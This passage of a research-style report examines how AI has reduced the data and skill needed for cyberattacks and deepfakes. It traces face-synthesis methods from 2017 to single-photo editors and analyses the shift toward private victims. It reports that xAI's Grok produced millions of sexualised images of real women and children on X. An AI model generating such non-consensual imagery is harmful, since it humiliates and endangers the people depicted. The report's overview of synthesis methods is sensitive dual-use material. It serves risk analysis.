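Whether newcomers are less harmful probably depends on what was stopping them. People who join when the price drops tend to have less to gain than those who were willing to pay before, because they didn't expect the attack to be worth the old price. This doesn't apply to people who lacked something they couldn't buy. A man who had only four photographs of his former partner may have been as determined as anyone, and he may do as much damage once four photographs are enough.

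Some evidence suggests that newcomers to profit-driven crime each do less harm. In Murray and colleagues' models, AI increases the number of attackers who target small firms with ransomware but barely changes the number who target large ones. On a forum that Hughes and colleagues studied, one member guessed that if 5,000 people tried to copy a scheme for making money from an AI-generated "influencer", 4,995 would fail. That guess fits the many complaints about low earnings.

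With harassment, there is less reason to expect newcomers to do less harm than existing attackers. A crude fake can still humiliate someone, and a newcomer who knows the victim personally may know exactly whose opinion the victim cares about.

### Expert estimates of the increase

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, from SaferAI and other institutions, published estimates of how AI changes the number of cyberattacks and the harm they do. Their nine scenarios range from amateur phishing, through data theft and ransomware, to infrastructure sabotage and espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario, they used past data to estimate their four factors (actors, attempts, success and damage) in a world without useful AI. They then estimated how these would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks.

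The researchers approached 43 human experts, and nine took part. These nine gave estimates only for ransomware against small firms, in two rounds with a discussion in between. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers had a language model play five different experts for the other eight scenarios.

With the AI of late 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the increase was largest for amateur phishing. The simulated experts explained that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. The estimates were higher still for hypothetical AI that could solve every benchmark task.

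Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled teams or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which lowered the averages, so at least part of the fall comes from the method.

Volume uplift, the increase in attempted attacks, was largest for amateur phishing and for data theft using bought passwords. Both involve attackers near the bottom of the skill range, as one would expect if AI mainly widened access. Across all nine scenarios, however, AI did not consistently help either weaker or stronger attackers more. No single factor dominated the increase in harm overall, and attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor in any scenario.

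The estimates are least reliable on the number of attackers. The human experts disagreed widely about quantities like this one, and their disagreement grew as the AI tasks became harder. One expert, asked to estimate an increase, gave a number only a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it. In the one scenario where simulated and human experts could be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 15% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. Eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts, whose estimates differ from human judgement on the factors that determine volume uplift, and nobody has the data to show which are more accurate.

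Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures at this stage. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. For their estimates, they assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI and that defenders don't respond to the new threat.

### When defenders gain too

That last assumption ignores the fact that defenders also benefit when a capability needs fewer inputs, which is a major objection to the whole model. Tucker and colleagues give the example of software that finds security flaws. Attackers can use it to break in, but developers can also use it to fix the flaws before releasing a program. The net effect depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage in that domain, how quickly people adopt the defences and which side improves faster.

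*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that AI makes much of defenders' work easier, including understanding unfamiliar code, reproducing a flaw and drafting a fix. A suspected flaw can be useful to a defender straight away, but an attacker may still need to do a lot of work to turn it into a working attack.

Defences can also reduce the number of attackers. In the condition for joining in, the attacker's payoff depends on the square of $\Theta$, the yield of the available routes. If better defences halve that yield, the fraudster who expected $1,000 now expects $250. That is less than the $100 of costs plus the $600 risk of arrest, so they give up. Defenders can therefore cancel out a 19-fold increase in fraudsters without cutting the success rate to a nineteenth, because some of the fraudsters will leave.

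This works only while attacking is expensive or risky. If the tools are almost free and nobody fears arrest, $250 is still worth pursuing, and even $25 is. Herley called cost "the principal brake on attacker effort". Lower requirements can therefore both bring in new attackers and make them harder to drive out.

Better defences can also give the most capable attackers a stronger reason to innovate, as *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* points out. Suppose a new route would get around the defences and restore the old payoff of $1,000. Finding it was worth nothing extra before the defences improved, but now it is worth up to $750.

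The objection is strongest where one defender can protect many people quickly. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of users, though it protects only those who install it. A bank can delay suspicious payments for all its customers. Speed still matters in these cases. Murray and colleagues left defences out of their models partly because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

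It is much weaker for sexual deepfakes of private individuals, which can humiliate even when nobody is fooled. Victims cannot install a fix that stops someone from using a photograph already online. Their protection depends mostly on how quickly platforms remove the image and whether its maker has reason to fear getting caught.

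## How image synthesis came to need one photograph

The number of pictures needed to fake someone's likeness fell from hundreds to one in several steps, as developers moved more of the learning into general models. The equipment and skill required also fell, but at different times.

### Face swaps trained on two people

The face swaps of 2017 used an autoencoder, a network with an encoder that compresses an image into a short description and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. To put Ann's face on Bea's body, the user trains one shared encoder on pictures of both women and a separate decoder for each. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) explain in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* that sharing the encoder pushes it to capture what the two faces have in common, such as pose and lighting, while each decoder learns what is particular to one woman. The user then encodes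 a frame of Bea and rebuilds it with Ann's decoder, which gives Ann's face with Bea's expression.

Ann's decoder is trained only on pictures of Ann. If none of them shows her laughing in profile, it has little basis for rendering her that way when Bea turns and laughs. This is why, as Mirsky and Lee point out, high-quality images of a specific person required many samples of that person.

Dolhansky and colleagues at Facebook used this method to make most of a collection of over 100,000 fake clips of paid actors, meant for training detection software. They trained on samples of 5,000 face frames, and each pair of people took about a day on one graphics processor. Training all of the more than 360,000 possible pairs in one group of 857 actors would have taken almost 1,000 years of processor time, so they trained only 6,683 pairs across the whole collection.

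Video at 25 frames a second supplies 5,000 frames in three minutes and 20 seconds, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a decoder needs variety. Singh, Sharma and Smeaton stressed this need in *Using GANs to Synthesise Minimum Training Data for Deepfake Generation* (2020). Some media reports put the minimum for a good deepfake at 500 images, but Singh and colleagues thought that this held only for footage with little facial emotion, and that the best results took many thousands. They wrote that the quality would be poor with only a few images. They thought this was one reason why so many deepfakes showed celebrities, who have thousands of pictures online, mostly facing the camera. For an ordinary person, they expected that someone would have to record video clips specially.

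They then tested whether a smaller but more varied set of images would be enough. They trained a face swap on 1,000 synthetic pictures of the television host John Oliver and got a near-realistic result. However, the software that made those pictures had been trained on 132,000 frames of Oliver. The experiment is therefore a good record of what researchers believed in 2020, but it gives almost no evidence about people with few photographs online.

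### Learning from other people first

A year earlier, a team at Samsung's AI centre in Moscow had shown how to avoid the problem for a simpler kind of fake. *Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models* (Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for making "talking heads", videos of a head and shoulders that the user controls by moving facial landmarks such as the corners of the mouth. Comparable systems needed several minutes of video or a large set of photographs, and then hours of training for each person.

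Zakharov and colleagues moved most of the training to an earlier stage that used videos of many other people. At each step, the system used a few frames of one person, plus the landmarks from another frame of the same person, to draw that other frame. This trained it to draw an unfamiliar person from a few frames. It could then draw a new person immediately from a summary of the available frames, or be tuned on those frames first for a better likeness.

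To test the results, they showed viewers three images of the same person and asked which one was fake. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Frames of the target | Viewers who found the fake, without tuning | Viewers who found the fake, with tuning | Tuning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 46% | 44 seconds |
| 8 | 40% | 39% | 85 seconds |
| 32 | 38% | 33% | 258 seconds |

This is a rare example of a requirement curve for real faces with human judges. If viewers either spotted the fake or guessed at random, 43% correct means they spotted it only about 15% of the time and guessed the rest. So even in 2019, viewers usually failed to spot a fake made from one frame, and with 32 frames they did no better than chance.

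The test was easy in some respects. The images were small stills, and the landmarks came from the same person as the face. A malicious user would normally want the victim's face to copy somebody else's movements, and Zakharov and colleagues acknowledge that using another person's landmarks produced a noticeable mismatch. Their landmarks also didn't control where the eyes looked.

The amount of data about other people seems to have mattered more than the amount about the target. When the system learned from a smaller video collection, viewers identified the fake 62% of the time with one frame of the target and 61% with 32, so the extra frames made almost no difference. With about ten times as many videos of other people, the one-frame figure dropped to between 43% and 46%. The two tests used different videos, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that general training can replace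 a lot of specific data for faces, as Hernandez and colleagues found for computer code.

### Tuning a general image model

Talking-head systems could only show a person talking, while the image generators that appeared around 2022 could draw almost any scene from a written description. But these generators couldn't draw a particular person or pet, because no description is detailed enough. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that three to five photographs were enough to teach a generator a particular subject. An earlier method for personalising a face generator had needed around 100 images. DreamBooth continues training the whole model on the photographs, each labelled with a rare word and an ordinary category such as "dog", so that the rare word comes to mean that particular subject. This training took about five minutes on one data-centre processor.

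The ordinary category connects the new subject to what the model already knows. In a test with five subjects, the likeness score was 0.74 with the correct category, 0.45 with a wrong one, and 0.30 with none. For comparison, real photographs of the same subject score about 0.77 against each other in the main dataset. The input photographs were the same in all three cases, so the difference came from how well the model could use its earlier learning.

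Ruiz and colleagues also measured how the likeness of one dog and one backpack changed with the number of photographs:

| Photographs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.798 | 0.851 | 0.871 | 0.876 | 0.864 |
| Backpack | 0.494 | 0.515 | 0.596 | 0.604 | 0.597 |

With a single photograph, the dog reached 91% of its best score and the backpack reached 82%. Ruiz and colleagues think the dog was easier because it belonged to a common breed that appeared often in the model's training data. The experiment included no people. Human faces might behave more like the dog because they are also common in training data, but viewers notice much smaller errors in a human face than in a corgi's. The experiment used only one subject of each kind, so the slight drop at five photographs may be noise.

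Tuning a whole model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces this by leaving the original model alone and learning a small correction to it. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of numbers, the adapted version is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 has a million entries, but if $B$ has ten columns and $A$ has ten rows, the correction has only 20,000. *From Pampas to Pixels* (2024), which used these methods to generate images of gaucho culture, explains that the saving makes it possible to train large models with limited graphics memory.

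LoRA reduced the hardware needed but not the number of images. Hawkins and colleagues reported a figure of 20 images for a consumer-grade computer, which is more than DreamBooth needed on far better hardware.

### Reading a face without any tuning

With the next methods, the user no longer has to train anything. A network that has already learned from a very large number of faces turns one photograph into a list of numbers describing whose face it is, and the image generator takes this list as an extra instruction. Mirsky and Lee's notation shows how this differs from the original face swap:

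$$x_g = M_t(E_s(x_s)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_g = M(E_1(x_s),\, E_2(x_t))$$

In both formulas, $x_s$ is a picture of the person supplying the pose and $x_g$ is the fake. On the left, the subscript in $M_t$ means that someone has trained the model on the target $t$. On the right, the model $M$ is the same for every target, and the target appears only as a picture, $x_t$, so switching to another victim means changing one input file.

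Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Way To Steal My Face*, say that tuning takes a lot of computing power and is sensitive to its settings, whereas these encoders are fast and easy to use. The change also weakened a defence that some people use, which is to add faint noise to their photographs to disrupt any model trained on them. Xiong and colleagues report that noise designed against tuning works much less well against encoders, and they propose noise intended to work against both.

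The general image editors of 2025 and 2026 removed the need for a separate encoder. The user uploads a photograph to an online service and describes the desired picture in a sentence. The same model that edits objects and scenery also extracts the person's appearance from the photograph.

A single photograph may not show the person's teeth, left ear or profile, so the software has to fill these in with plausible detail. The result can look like a real photograph of a slightly different person.

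### Images, equipment and skill fell at different times

The table puts the methods side by side. The dates are approximate, and older methods stayed in use after newer ones appeared.

| Method | Learned from the target | Learned beforehand from others | Images of the target | Computing for each target | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired face swap (2017) | The whole face | Little or nothing | Hundreds to thousands | About a day on one graphics processor | Running and correcting a long training process |
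| Few-shot talking head (2019) | Adjustments to a general head | How heads look and move | 1 to 32 | Under a second, or up to about four minutes with tuning | Working with research code |
| Tuned image generator (2022) | What one new word refers to | How people, objects and scenes look | 3 to 5, or about 20 | About 5 to 15 minutes | Choosing pictures and running a short training process |
| Single-image encoder (from 2023) | Nothing in advance; it reads the face at the time of use | How to describe any face | 1 | No training | Installing and running a model |
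| Hosted editor (2025 and 2026) | Nothing in advance; it reads the face at the time of use | How to carry out almost any edit | 1 | None on the user's own machine | Writing a sentence |

By 2019, image synthesis needed only one photograph, at least for talking heads, but the user still needed suitable hardware and the ability to run code. Hosted editors removed both of these requirements years later, although their providers can refuse requests. An evaluator who dated "one-photo deepfakes" to 2019 would have the image requirement right but could greatly overestimate how many people were able to make one at that time.

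*Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues, 2023) shows how much skill still mattered when target data was plentiful. The researchers gave 39 university volunteers about three hours of video of one member of the research team, and two hours to fake a video of him saying a sentence he had never said, using any software they could find. Only 23.1% produced a complete fake with both sound and video. In a second session, the researchers supplied the software and tutorials, and 58.6% of the 29 people who came back succeeded.

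Part of that improvement may be due to practice or to less interested volunteers dropping out. But the volunteers in a small pilot had said that finding the right tool was the hardest part. All of them had taken at least an introductory course in computing or visual effects, so the general public would probably have done worse. Most of the people who failed the first time would have gained nothing from a method that needed one photograph instead of three hours of video, unless it was also easier to find and use. Even the successful fakes weren't good, since human examiners marked every one as fake or suspicious.

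For some narrow uses, the skill requirement fell first. *Robust Deepfake On Unrestricted Media* (2022) notes that commercial apps launched since 2017 let people with no technical knowledge swap faces. According to Mehta and colleagues, the most accessible of these apps mainly put a face into ready-made clips with fixed sound, such as songs and film dialogue. A person with no skill could therefore make a friend appear to sing, but not to confess to a crime.

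### What a face-similarity score measures

To compare these methods, researchers need a number for how much a generated face resembles the real person. The usual choice comes from face recognition. A recognition network turns each picture of a face into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Its training makes arrows for the same person point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows $u$ and $v$:

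$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. Two genuine photographs of one person don't score 1, because age, lighting and expression also affect the embedding. In the test set used in *AnyPhoto* (Yuan, 2026), such pairs averaged 0.52.

A fake can therefore score too high on similarity to its reference photograph. Yuan compared the output of several methods with the reference photograph and with another real photograph of the same person that had not been used as input. One single-image encoder scored 0.73 against the reference, higher than a second real photograph would have scored, but only 0.46 against the other photograph. It had probably copied the expression and lighting of the reference along with the identity. An early version of Yuan's own method scored 0.82 against the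 reference, and when prompted for a line drawing, it produced one with what looked like a photographic face pasted into it.

Copying can fool other measures too. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which software has to pick out the right subject from a gallery of similar ones, but finds that pasting in a copy of the object earns an almost perfect score. A copied face is no use to someone who wants to show the victim in a new pose or with a new expression. Comparing the output with a photograph the model hasn't seen is a better test. The first general editors were more convenient than the specialised face encoders but generally did worse by that measure. Three editors from 2025 scored between 0.32 and 0.43 in Yuan's single-person test, while the face encoders scored between 0.43 and 0.46.

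The score can also differ from human judgement. In the 2019 talking-head study, the version tuned on 32 frames scored lower on face similarity than the version without tuning (0.45 versus 0.48), yet viewers found the tuned fakes harder to spot. Zakharov and colleagues observed that the measure gives higher scores to blurry images.

### What extra photographs still buy

The most direct recent evidence comes from a benchmark published in September 2026. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, compared hosted editors working from one photograph with the same editors connected to a stored profile, which a separate system had learned from several "enrolment" photographs of the person. They used about 300 people. The figures below are average face-similarity scores for one of the editors, NB2:

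| Task | One photograph | Profile from several photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the person in a new scene | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Editing an existing picture | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Pictures where the face is under a tenth of the image height | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| After four edits in a row | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The profile made less difference with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, raising the score for new scenes from 0.64 to 0.78. Without the profile, similarity still fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 over four edits, because each edit starts from the slightly wrong face left by the one before.

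There are two reasons to discount these gains. Ren and colleagues work for the company that sells the profile system. They also measured similarity against the average embedding of the same enrolment photographs that the profile had learned from, which gives the profile an advantage. To see how large this could be, suppose that any two real photographs of a person score $\rho = 0.52$, as in Yuan's test set, and that the average covers five of them. A new, genuine photograph would then score

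$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{(1+4\rho)/5}} \approx 0.66$$

against the average, while a copy of one of the five would score $\sqrt{(1+4\rho)/5} \approx 0.78$. The five is invented, and Ren and colleagues tested different people, so these numbers only illustrate the problem. But they show that a gap of 0.12 could appear between two equally real photographs, just because one had been part of the average. That is most of the gain with GPT-Image-2, though only about half of the gain with NB2.

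A second test in the same study avoids this problem. Ten volunteers and people who knew them compared pairs of pictures without knowing which method had made each one. Across about 1,000 comparisons, the two versions with a profile ranked highest. This is better evidence than the scores are that extra photographs matter to viewers who know the person, though the sample of ten volunteers was small and the judges were rating overall quality as well as likeness.

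The size of the gain also depends on how close a likeness is required. Ren and colleagues plotted the share of outputs that passed as the right person at different similarity thresholds. At lenient thresholds, most outputs passed regardless of the method used. Pass rates differed between methods at strict thresholds, especially above 0.6.

For methods that can use several photographs, the benefit of adding more seems to level off quickly. *Personalized Face Super-Resolution with Identity Decoupling and Fitting* (Yang, Guo et al., 2025) varied the number of reference photographs from two to ten for ten people and found that gains diminished beyond about five. Its method restores a badly degraded picture of the person, which already supplies the background and rough layout. Generating a new scene might need more references, or fewer if nobody checks the details against an original.

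*Redirecting the Flow* (2026) found a similar pattern for pictures of pets and objects. Each added reference improved likeness by less than the one before, and more references made each image take longer to generate. Three references gave a good balance. DreamBooth's results for a dog and a backpack were best with four photographs. The exception is the talking-head study, in which viewers were worse at spotting fakes made from 32 frames than fakes made from eight. That study used an older method with much less general training, but it was also the only one of these experiments in which people judged human faces at each number of images. It is therefore too early to conclude that five photographs are as good as 50 for fooling a careful viewer.

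### Where one photograph is enough

One photograph is now enough for a still picture or short clip that strangers will see briefly. The person has to be recognisable and the picture has to look real, and current editors can usually manage both. This includes much of the material that people use to humiliate someone, where a caption or name can make up for an imperfect likeness, and fake profile pictures of someone the viewer has never met.

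More photographs still help when the viewer knows the person well, when the face is small in a wide shot, or when the head turns to an angle that the one photograph doesn't show. They also help with a long series of pictures of the same person, because small errors that would go unnoticed in one image become visible when they vary from image to image. Group scenes are harder too. Ren and colleagues found that likeness fell for the hosted editors as the number of people in the picture grew.

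There is less evidence for video. The one-picture system of Luo and colleagues produces a stable face, but not necessarily one that a sister or a colleague would accept, so an attacker who has to convince a close relative on a long call has a reason to look for more pictures. If the gains level off at around five pictures, the attacker needs only about four more, and someone with one clear photograph online will often have them.

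## How a lower data requirement widens the range of victims

When making a fake of someone required hundreds of photographs, the potential victims were mostly people with many public pictures. Now that one photograph is often enough, they include nearly everyone with a social media profile or a picture on an employer's website. How many more attacks this leads to depends on whether attackers care who the victim is.

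### Attackers with one victim in mind

A shortage of photographs could stop an attacker who wanted to fake one particular person, such as a classmate, a colleague or a former partner. It never limited attackers who didn't mind who the victim was, such as someone who wanted to sell sexual fakes or just look at them, because they could pick an actress with thousands of pictures online.

An imaginary office has 100 staff. Ninety have at least one photograph online, and two of those, a part-time model and the host of a popular cooking channel, have at least 300. Fifty attackers each want to fake a different, specific member of staff, and these 50 targets are typical of the office. Another 50 attackers would fake anyone who works there. All 100 attackers have the skill and equipment, and each makes one fake if they can.

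| | 300 photographs needed | One photograph needed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff whom a fake could depict | 2 | 90 |
| Possible attacker-victim pairs, attackers with one person in mind | 1 | 45 |
| Possible attacker-victim pairs, indifferent attackers | 100 | 4,500 |
| Fakes by attackers with one person in mind | 1 | 45 |
| Fakes by indifferent attackers | 50 | 50 |

The number of possible pairs rises 45-fold in both groups. The additional 4,400 pairs only give the indifferent attackers more victims to choose from, because each of these attackers still makes one fake. All 44 additional fakes come from attackers who have a specific person in mind.

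The same example shows why a change in the mix of victims is hard to interpret. Before the data requirement falls, all 51 fakes depict the two well-photographed people. After it falls, other staff appear in 44 of the 95 fakes, or 46%, if the indifferent attackers stay with those two people. If the indifferent attackers instead choose at random from the 90, the figure is about 98%. Either way, a researcher who saw only the fakes would find many more victims among other staff, but couldn't tell how much of the change came from new attackers and how much from old attackers choosing new victims.

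Among attackers with one victim in mind, the lower requirement probably helps most those who know the victim only slightly, since former partners often had plenty of pictures already. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* quotes a post asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes, which seems aimed at people interested in someone they know rather than in film stars.

A lower data requirement also means that potential victims can no longer protect themselves by just posting fewer pictures. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,314 US teenagers in autumn 2025, reports that 67% were at least somewhat worried about appearing in AI sexual content without their consent. Of these, 23% were posting pictures and videos of themselves less often and 30% had made their accounts private. Cutting 400 public pictures to 100 would once have put someone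 below a 300-image requirement, but getting below a one-image requirement means removing every picture. A private account still keeps out strangers, but not a classmate who is already an approved follower.

### Why private victims are hard to count

Much of the research on victims has looked at places where people publicly share fakes or the means of making them. In May 2025, Hawkins and colleagues reported finding almost 35,000 downloadable image models on public sites, each intended to depict an identifiable person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,083 models the researchers labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. The subjects ranged from world-famous singers and actors to someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Twenty images and 15 minutes could be enough to make such a model, but the makers of some of the most popular ones reported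 using around 200 images.

The average model had about 430 downloads, so once one person had collected photographs of a woman, hundreds of others could make pictures of her without collecting any. When the victim is famous, one uploader can meet the data requirement for everyone else. Nobody is likely to have done this for a colleague or a neighbour, so a method that needs only one photograph makes a much bigger difference to people who want to fake somebody obscure.

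The study couldn't measure how common private victims are. Hawkins and colleagues found most of the models by searching for the tag "Celebrity", and people have little reason to post a model of an unknown person on a public site. They also generated no images, for ethical reasons, so the downloads can't show how many sexual pictures people made with the models.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts in early 2026 from an anonymous board where people request fakes, and identified 24,105 sexual AI images and videos. Private individuals appeared in 55.8% of them, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Requests for fakes of private people outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one, even though the paper counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity.

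Cui and colleagues attribute the shift partly to the fall from about 20 photographs to one. The comparison with 4.7% only weakly supports this, because a forum that earlier researchers had studied allowed only celebrities as subjects, so much of the jump may come from studying a different site. A comparison within the board is more useful. Private people appeared in 60.3% of the videos, which makers can produce directly from one picture, and in 53.5% of the images, for which many makers use shared models of particular celebrities. The gap is in the direction one would expect if the need for more photographs had been an obstacle, but it is small, and the software that sorted celebrities from private people was right only 88% of the time in a test on 100 images.

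Cui and colleagues give several reasons why earlier work overlooked private victims. Just 50 celebrities accounted for 38% of the celebrity material on the board, and the same celebrity could appear in dozens of threads. Fakes of private people rarely left the thread where someone had requested them. Private victims also get little press coverage.

The teenagers' answers to Common Sense Media fit this account. Among those who had seen AI sexual content, 64% had seen celebrities in it and 24% had seen themselves or people they knew. But among those who had made such content or knew someone who had, 63% said it depicted themselves or people they knew, so the content that circulates widely is a poor guide to what people make.

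Surveys of victims avoid some of these problems. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. That is far too many people to all be celebrities. The figure leaves out anyone who never learned that a fake of them existed.

There is good evidence that many victims are now private individuals. The evidence that this happened because fewer photographs are needed is much weaker, because nobody seems to have studied one community from before the requirement fell until after, while its rules about whom members could depict stayed the same.

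### The Grok surge

An episode on the social media site X was closer to an experiment, but it involved a different requirement. xAI's chatbot Grok has a public account on X where users can ask it to alter pictures. One photograph was already enough, and the ability was not new. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 news report of Grok removing women's clothes in pictures on X, and an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) notes that victims had raised concerns well before the wider public noticed.

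*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that X added an "edit image" button in late December 2025. The Independent gives the date as 29 December. Users still needed one image, but the rest of the process took less effort. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini.

In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images that Grok posted in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days, about 14 times as many.

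The two main estimates of how many of these images were sexualised come from the Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit whose figures appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million |
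| Period of the estimate | Nine days from 31 December | 11 days from 29 December |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

Both organisations used AI to classify the images, and the Times reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center used a random sample of 20,000 images, so sampling error would change its total by only about 30,000 either way. The gap of over a million therefore comes almost entirely from what each organisation counted. The Center included anyone in underwear or swimwear, while the Times chose a conservative reading and left out men and children. The Center's estimate for children, more than 23,000 images, is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error could change it by about a fifth.

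Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives a third count, of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour over one day. That is roughly 160,000 a day, similar in scale to the Times estimate's average of 200,000. None of these counts can show whether the person in a particular picture had agreed to it.

The button's arrival can't account for the whole 14-fold rise, because at least some users already had the button on 29 and 30 December, the last two of the nine days before Musk's posts. Even if Grok had made all 311,762 of the earlier images on those two days, the rate would have been about 156,000 a day, compared with about 490,000 a day from 31 December. Output therefore at least tripled after the button arrived. The obvious new factor was that Musk had advertised the feature to an enormous audience, though some of the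 delay may be the time people take to discover a new button.

Grok also posted its pictures in public replies, which showed other users what to ask for and gave the requester an audience. Someone who wants to humiliate a woman in front of her followers gets more from a public reply than from a private app that makes the same picture. The surge may therefore have happened as much because the reward was greater as because less effort was needed.

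The end of the surge is better evidence that access matters. On 8 January, X limited image generation on Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). The share showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half at the turn of the year to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Publicity can't explain this decline, since the story was in the news worldwide at the time. But X was also changing its filters during the same days, several governments had opened investigations, and a subscription makes a user easier to trace. It is hard to know which of these put people off.

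Some of the activity may also have moved to Grok's own app and website. Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions on X did not apply there, and users could still make sexual content in private. By June 2026, researchers quoted in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* thought newer filters had reduced sexual images of real people.

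Most of the people in Grok's images were probably not famous. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 of the images from 25 December to 1 January and found recognisable public figures in only 6%. That figure is a share of all the images, including harmless ones, and the software used to identify public figures may have missed minor celebrities. Of the replies that mentioned Grok, 97.5% were under someone else's post.

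That last figure points to a kind of attacker missing from the office example. A man scrolling through X sees a stranger's holiday picture and asks Grok to undress her. He had no victim in mind beforehand, and he chose her from the pictures in front of him rather than from everyone with a photograph online. When one photograph is enough and the editing tool is on the same site, ordinary people can become victims of attackers who had no prior interest in them. The presence of private individuals among Grok's victims is therefore not evidence that attackers with a grudge against one person have become more common.

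### Who makes the images

When making a fake took some skill, a few people made fakes for many others. Hawkins and colleagues found that one user had uploaded 975 of the models, though half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, most requesters couldn't make the images themselves and relied on a small core of skilled members, the busiest of whom produced 780 items. Because these members did the skilled work, the requesters mainly had to supply a photograph of the victim.

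With Grok, people who wanted such a picture could make it themselves. The 20,000 images that Bouchaud collected were requested by 8,500 different users, not just a handful of enthusiasts. Among the minority of requesters whose profiles showed a face or a recognisable first name, software judged about 83% to be male.

Phone apps have also made these tools easy to get. In October 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* reported that test accounts registered to a young teenager could reach 135 apps that can produce nude or sexual images from an ordinary photograph, and that parental controls made little difference. The researchers tested the apps on AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. Apple tightened its rules after the researchers contacted it, and Google said it had suspended apps that broke its policies.

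The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue between them, but these totals are a poor measure of abuse. The researchers searched for ordinary phrases such as "face swap" and "AI photo editor" as well as more explicit ones, so the totals include downloads by people who only wanted to edit ordinary photos. The apps' ability to do this at all matters more than their popularity, because it means that someone with a phone no longer needs skill, equipment or access to a criminal forum.

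Surveys of young people give a better idea of how many use such tools. In the Common Sense Media survey, 8% of teenagers (11% of boys and 4% of girls) said they had made AI sexual content. That includes pictures of fictional characters and of the teenagers themselves, so the share who reported making a sexual picture of another real person must be lower. Some who had done so may not have admitted it.

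*More Teens Than You Think Have Been 'Deepfake' Targets* (Banerji, 2025) describes another survey, in which one in eight people aged 13 to 20 personally knew a target of deepfake nude imagery and one in 17 had been a target. The first figure can be higher than the second because a whole year group may be familiar with a single case.

Repeated surveys show no sign that sexual deepfakes became more common in schools while one-photograph tools were spreading, though a steady increase might be expected to appear in them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, found in 2024 that 15% of high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake connected with their school in the past year, according to Government Technology. The equivalent figure in its 2025 report, cited by Common Sense Media, was 12%. The three-point difference may be noise.

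The number of victims may still have increased. Students answer yes whether they have heard of one incident or ten, so the figure can stay flat while incidents multiply in schools that already had one. Students may also talk less about something that no longer surprises them. Both surveys came before the Grok surge and the app-store findings of 2026, so they can't show what has happened in schools since.

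## How many seconds of speech a voice clone needs

A few seconds of someone's speech are enough to copy their voice, much as one photograph is enough to copy a face. For voices, though, the number of seconds needed has hardly fallen since 2018, while the likeness they produce has improved.

### From hours of one voice to a few seconds

Text-to-speech software used to learn one speaker at a time. Developers recorded someone reading aloud in a studio and trained a model on the recordings and their transcripts. *MambaVoiceCloning* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses a public collection of this kind for training, with 24 hours of speech from a single speaker. A model trained this way could read any text, but only in that person's voice. Copying someone else meant starting again with hours of clean, transcribed speech, which hardly any private individual has online.

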